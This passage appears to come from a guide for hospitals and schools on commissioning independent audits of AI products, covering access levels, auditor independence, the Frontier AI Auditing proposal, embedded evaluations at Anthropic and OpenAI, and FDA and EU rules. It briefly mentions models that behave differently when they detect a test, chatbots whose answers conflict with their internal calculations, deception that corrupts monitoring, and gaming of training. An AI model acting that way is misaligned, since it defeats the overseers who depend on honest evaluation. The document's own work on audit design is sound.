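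The auditor may also have secrets to protect. Suppose a school district wants to know whether the essays it uses to test an AI essay marker were in the marker's training data. The developer won't hand over the data, and the district doesn't want to hand over the essays, because the developer could then train on them. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep private.

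They argue that current arrangements mostly protect the developer. Evaluators commonly send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the company knew the official test in detail, so its cars' software could recognise the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and weaken the emission controls at other times. An AI developer may not need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place.

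One solution is a neutral third party that sees both the model and the test cases and tells each side only what it needs to know. This seems the most practical choice for a hospital or school, although both sides have to trust the third party and the developer has to give up some control. Secure chips could do a similar job, but an early demonstration could run only standard tests and still revealed the model's structure to the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a mathematical guarantee that a developer isn't recording the test questions.

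Keeping an auditor's methods secret from the developer can also make an audit less effective. After one outside evaluation, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can instead give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend some time rediscovering what the developer already knows. A hospital could also explain its methods to the developer after the results are in, and use new cases next time.

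### Matching the access to the question

Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems can see a system's source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only if tests and documents have proved insufficient. They must keep the code confidential.

A buyer can put a similar order into its contract, which gives the developer less reason to object. But the buyer shouldn't have to run every possible test before seeing the code, because reading it answers some questions faster, such as how the short sepsis program treats a missing lactate result.

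The contract also has to make the access usable. McConvey and colleagues cite research that found audit rights often achieve little, because the systems are complex and vendors don't cooperate fully. It would help if the contract named each file the auditor will receive, the person at the developer who will answer questions, and a deadline for the files and the answers.

| The hospital's or school's question | Least access that can answer it | What the auditor does |
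|---|---|---|
| Does the sepsis score find enough of our cases? | Black-box | Compares the scores with patients' charts |
| Does the essay marker treat English learners differently? | Black-box | Compares its marks with teachers' marks in each group, ideally for 2,500 pupils per group |
| Why does a score rank one group too low? | Outside-the-box (training target and data) | Checks what the developer trained it to predict, and on whose records |
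| Did the training data include our test essays? | Outside-the-box (training data) | Searches the data, or asks a neutral third party to do it |
| How does the program treat every patient with a missing result? | Outside-the-box (source code), plus the weights if the model learned from data | Follows the missing value through the calculation |
| Are the developer's reported answers genuine? | Black-box if the auditor can run the cases, otherwise at least grey-box | Reruns a sample, or checks the answers against raw scores and internal layers |
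| Does a chatbot give bad advice in common situations? | Black-box | Asks realistic questions, several times each |
| Could unusual wording make it give dangerous advice? | Black-box to find examples, white-box for a thorough search | Searches for such wording, though finding none doesn't prove that none exists |
| Does a chatbot give answers that conflict with its internal calculations? | Grey-box (one internal layer) | Uses a detector trained on the same kind of lie |

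## Commissioning an audit that others can rely on

An auditor with the right access can satisfy the hospital that hired it, but patients, regulators and other hospitals see only the report. To rely on it, they need to know who chose and paid the auditor, who set the questions, and whether anyone could remove unfavorable findings.

HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants, hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing company, to examine its product. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Outsider Oversight* that the audit covered HireVue's documents on just one of its assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. HireVue controlled the scope, handled the publicity and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results. Pymetrics, another hiring company, helped its auditors frame their questions. Raji and colleagues argue that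 an audit may be no different in practice from the company checking itself when the company picks and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see and has few obligations afterwards.

### Who chooses and who pays

An audit that a hospital commissions to check a seller's sepsis score is called a second-party audit, because it is done on behalf of a customer. The auditor has no reason to please the seller, but may still want to please the hospital, whose managers may have spent a year installing the software and want to hear that it works. If patients are meant to rely on the report, someone other than those managers should choose the auditor.

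Raji and colleagues collected evidence from other industries on how such arrangements affect the results.

| Arrangement | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Who pays | In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them instead of the firms they audited |
| Who chooses | Car owners who can pick their own inspector pick lenient ones |
| Other business | Emissions testing centres with more to sell to car owners were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits |
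| Familiarity | In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with places they had inspected before |
| Training | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and training with peer review made them more consistent |
| Warning | Patients at 205 English hospitals found them cleaner during periods when inspections took place |

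None of these studies is about AI, but an emissions test has a clearer right answer than an audit of an AI system that marks essays. An auditor of AI therefore probably has more room to be lenient. The evidence on requiring companies to change auditors regularly is mixed, because a new auditor sees the system afresh but needs time to learn how it works.

A group of hospitals could copy the common fund, with each paying a share and a university or professional body picking the auditor. This also prevents a seller from hiring several auditors and publishing only the best report. Suppose a sepsis score catches 75% of cases, and each auditor tests it on 100 cases. An honest auditor has about a 15% chance of finding 80% or better. If the seller hires five, the chance that at least one does is about 56% (1 − 0.85⁵). *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends registering the questions, the measures and the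 criteria for success before the results are known, which makes a missing report easier to notice.

### Who sets the questions

Whoever sets an audit's scope can influence the result without anybody cheating. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's sepsis model did much better in the emergency department than in intensive care, so a seller that limited the audit to emergency patients would get a better figure.

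Raji and colleagues suggest replacing vague audit questions such as "Is there bias?" with questions that have a standard attached, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law. A hospital can likewise give the auditor a testable claim that specifies the population, threshold and margin of error. The auditor should also be free to follow up anything unexpected. For example, if the auditor finds that the software never alerts for patients without a lactate result, they must be able to report it even if the contract covers only accuracy.

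### What to publish, and what follows a failure

A developer can fairly remove trade secrets from an audit report, but it should not be able to remove findings. The report should state what kind of information the developer removed and whether any conclusion depended on it. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a report is short because the system is good or because the developer cut it.

Raji and colleagues propose a public register with at least a summary of every audit. They also describe a compromise from financial auditing, in which the US board that inspects accounting firms keeps certain criticisms private if the firm corrects the problem within 12 months. That gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but a hospital shouldn't copy it without changes. If an audit finds that a sepsis score misses half of the cases on surgical wards, every hospital that uses the score needs to know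 that week. The seller could reasonably have three months to fix the fault before the public report appears.

The contract should state what happens after a bad result. For the sepsis score, the hospital might agree to turn off the alerts if the auditor finds that the score caught 71 or fewer of 100 cases, and to turn them back on only after a second audit. The second audit matters because a developer's promise to fix a problem is itself an unverified assurance. Facebook had said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, but repeated audits showed that it was still doing so.

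### An assurance process tried on two systems

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a complete process for outside examiners and tried it out. They call it "assurance" instead of an audit because it looks at how an organisation built a system as well as how the system performs, ideally several times during development. It has four steps:

1. List the leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users of the system, and the people it affects.
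2. Interview them about each stage, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring, and collect the data, code, models and documents.
3. Grade the process and the outcome separately in each area, on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
4. Give the whole system one of four grades, with recommendations based on what the next level up would require.

One area is whether the system fits the organisation's work. A team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how people do the task now, and the lowest outcome grade if the existing way is better.

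The lowest of the four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The other three range from falling short of basic expectations to following best practice. A separate grade for inadequate access is a good idea for any audit, because it shows when a developer has withheld data. Without it, the developer could get a favourable report based only on the parts it chose to show.

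The researchers tried the process on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing four employees at the firm and seven people at the agency. They also presented it to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is sound, is usable in different organisations and can find problems specific to each system. They also found that it must be flexible and that timing matters. The firm had already retired its tool when the examiners arrived, so recommendations could no longer improve it.

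Kim and colleagues describe this evidence as exploratory, and a hospital should treat it that way. They designed the grading scale using what they learned from the document tool, then graded the same tool with it, so only the housing tool was a fairly independent test. Nobody compared the results with those of an ordinary audit. The process calls for interviews with the people a system affects, but none of the 11 people interviewed about the two tools were in that group. The areas also carry equal weight, which seems wrong for a sepsis score, where missed cases matter more than the quality of the business plan. A hospital could still use the interview questions and grades and add its own measurements of accuracy.

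### Four levels of assurance for the largest developers

Vendors of AI scribes and tutors often build them on models from much larger companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and others, covers audits of those larger companies. It defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most advanced, and proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can see how much an audit could have missed.

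| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Differences between the documents and what staff really do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some internal calculations, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, hidden systems, skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
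| 3, high | Several years | All models from the inside, and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes level 3 as at least very difficult in early 2026 and level 4 as infeasible. The cost estimates are loose.

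A conclusion such as "we found no evidence that the system can assist with cyberattacks" means much more after a level 3 audit than after a level 1 audit. After three weeks at level 1, it means that the auditor found nothing with standard tests and mostly accepted the company's statements without checking them.

The proposal also argues for auditing the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine the safest product while a riskier one is in use elsewhere, or test a model before the company changes the model's filters. When a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it can't see, as financial auditors sometimes do.

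The proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require waiting periods when people move between auditor and company. It also asks for progress by the end of 2026 towards ending direct payment of auditors by the companies they audit. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. The case for outside checks is strong anyway, but the proposal is a design, and nobody has yet shown that its upper levels work.

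### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in late 2026

The two developers now let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both choose their own evaluators and that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays Accenture and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

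METR's first results under close access show the value and limits of such an arrangement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether a finding depended on the removed material. Readers can't check METR's reasoning in full, but they can see that it was willing to contradict the company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

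OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually clear terms for its six weeks at the company:

- Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access.
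- OpenAI sees the report before release and can request the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which covers four months of work by a team of six at OpenAI, describes a similar right to explain the limits of that work.

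OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Von Arx's objection is serious because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down.

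### What those audits mean for a clinic or a school

A clinic that buys an AI scribe can check its notes against recordings, but it can't find out how well the model's developer protects patients' data from theft, or whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine risks that matter to clinics and schools, including false medical information, stolen user data and the encouragement of self-harm. One audit of a large developer could also serve thousands of products.

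The audits under way in late 2026 cover little of this. METR measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Transluce is examining how well OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and attempts to game their training. A good result would make a clinic somewhat more confident in the model, but it wouldn't show how often the scribe invents an allergy. The scribe's maker adds its own instructions, speech recognition and links to patient records, and may use a different version of the model. An auditor of the large developer sees none of these, so the clinic still has to test the finished product. It should be suspicious of a seller that offers a report on the underlying model as evidence about the seller's own software.

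### What US law has someone else check

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device before its maker can sell it. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker runs the tests and the FDA reviews the results. Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that the agency largely relied on companies' own benchmarks, which used limited data from past cases.

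Later figures suggest that many devices still had little clinical testing. Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 AI devices in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. For 56% of the devices, public documents reported a clinical performance study, and for 24% they stated that none had been done. Of the devices with a study, 8% had a prospective one, which follows new patients, and 2% had a randomised one. Some simple devices may not need a clinical study, and makers may have done studies that the public documents leave out. Still, a hospital can't assume that a cleared device has been tested in a trial like the Swedish mammography trial.

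Clearance also applies only to a stated use. Chauhan (2026), in *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)*, advises doctors to get the submission number, find the device in the FDA's public list, and compare its official indications word for word with the sales material. Chauhan, a family physician and former operating executive, says the two often differ. Most AI scribes fall outside the device rules, so no regulator has examined them.

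Chauhan also recommends asking about calibration, or whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a score gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 should deteriorate. A model developed in a hospital where 20% of patients deteriorate may give risks that are far too high in a clinic where 4% do, even if it ranks patients correctly. A clearance based on other hospitals' patients can't rule out this error.

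### What the EU's AI Act has someone else check

The AI Act treats many medical and educational systems as high-risk but doesn't require an outside check for all of them. Under medical device law, most software that guides diagnosis or treatment must already be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. Developers assess most high-risk systems in education themselves.

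| System | Who assesses it before sale | When the Act's high-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Software that guides diagnosis or treatment | Usually a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
| Emergency triage software that isn't a medical device | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| Software that decides admissions, marks pupils' work, places pupils at a level or watches for cheating in tests | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
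| AI scribe that only writes notes | Usually nobody, unless its maker claims a medical purpose | Usually not high-risk |
| AI tutor that only explains | Usually nobody | Usually not high-risk |

An amendment in July 2026 postponed both dates. The separate rules for medical devices still apply, so a notified body has to assess the software they cover.

Under the Act, a developer that assesses its own system has to prepare technical documents, check its own quality system and sign a declaration, and the authorities can investigate later. But an exam board that buys an essay-marking system in 2028 may find that nobody outside the company has examined it. The board should ask for the technical documents and commission its own test. It is harder to tell whether the Act covers AI-text detectors, because it refers to cheating during tests and many schools use detectors on homework.

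### What hospitals and schools do now

Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports on interviews with 25 health-system executives by KLAS Research and a centre at UPMC. Twenty-three said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before using them. Some run formal test cases with the seller, some compare the software's output with people's work, and others run only a limited pilot. Only 11 of the 25 organisations have a data platform or other environment for testing such tools. Several executives said testing is difficult when the AI is part of a larger product from the same company.

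The sample is small, and the executives were describing their own organisations. Even if the 92% is right, it does not distinguish a few weeks of friendly use from a silent trial with a fixed threshold. If a hospital hears that others have evaluated a product, it should ask what they measured and whether it can see the results.

Doctors seem to want someone else to validate AI systems. Chauhan cites the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, in which 81% of physicians used AI professionally and 88% said that validation by a trusted entity would make them more comfortable adopting it. Small practices rarely have anyone who could do the validation. Chauhan advises them to get commitments in writing and note what the seller won't sign. This protects the practice legally but doesn't measure how well the software works.

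Schools in the US have even less outside help, because no federal agency clears educational software before sale as the FDA does for devices. State testing agencies, such as those in Texas and Massachusetts, check the engines that mark their exams, but the states also chose those engines and have a reason to defend them. For an AI tutor or a detector, the district is often the only body that can check it.

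### Writing the audit into the contract

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs. Besides the terms on access and updates, the contract could include these:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The buyer, or a body that both sides accept, chooses. The seller can object only to a stated conflict of interest or security risk |
| Payment | The fee doesn't depend on the result, and the auditor sells nothing else to either side |
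| Scope | The buyer sets the questions, and the auditor can add to them |
| Seller's reply | The seller has 14 days to correct errors of fact and mark trade secrets, but can't delete a finding |
| Publication | The buyer can publish a summary and give the full findings to regulators and other customers |
| Records | The seller keeps the input, output and exact version for each case for three years |
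| Failure | Named results allow the buyer to suspend the software, get it repaired and audited again at the seller's expense, or leave with a refund |
| Suppliers | The seller passes on the same rights over any model it rents, or lists the rights it can't obtain |

The contract term on records comes from Chauhan, who wants a practice to be able to reconstruct, three years later, exactly what the software did for one patient. An auditor needs the same records to investigate a complaint. Because the records contain patients' data, the contract also has to specify who can open them.

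A small company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't promise an auditor access to it, so the last term lets the seller list what it can't obtain. Cost is the other obstacle. A clinic can't pay $300,000, the lower estimate for a level 1 audit, but 30 hospitals could split it for $10,000 each. An audit of one AI scribe or sepsis score should also cost less than an audit of a frontier developer.

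### When the developer refuses

A seller may refuse an audit for reasons other than bad software, such as having too few staff to support one or fearing that a competitor will learn something. The buyer should first ask whether the seller would accept a confidential inspection, a neutral third party or a narrower set of questions. If the contract doesn't forbid testing or publishing the results, the buyer can still run a silent trial or re-mark a sample of essays with little help from the seller.

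If important questions remain open, the buyer can limit the software to uses where a mistake does little damage. A school system could have teachers mark every essay and use the engine to flag marks to recheck. In the Texas sample, the engine and the human readers differed by at least two marks on 7% of third-grade essays. At that rate, a district with 5,000 essays would reread about 350. A wrong mark from the engine would waste a few minutes of a teacher's time but wouldn't lower a pupil's grade.

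A hospital can similarly treat a sepsis alert as an extra reason to examine a patient, and never treat a low score as a reason to observe someone less. Nurses would still use their usual checklist for everyone. This protects patients only if nurses don't become less careful when the software gives no alert, so the hospital should keep counting the cases nurses find with the checklist. Human review protects people less when the reviewer sees only the software's output, as when a doctor checks an AI scribe's note without the recording.

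Choosing another product makes sense if a competitor accepts the audit and its product performs about as well. The buyer shouldn't give up much accuracy for a contract that allows an audit, but it has to compare figures of the same kind, because a tested sensitivity of 75% may be better than an advertised 85% that nobody can check. Switching may be impractical for a hospital whose records company supplies the score. That hospital may have more influence if it joins other customers in making the same demand.

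If a seller won't let doctors examine the validation data, Chauhan would have them record the refusal and withdraw. That is the right response when the software would make decisions that are hard to reverse and the buyer can't test it independently. Withdrawing is easier to accept when the existing method works reasonably well. A school that can't learn its detector's false-positive rate loses little by giving up the detector, since it has to look at the drafts and talk to the pupil to settle an accusation anyway.
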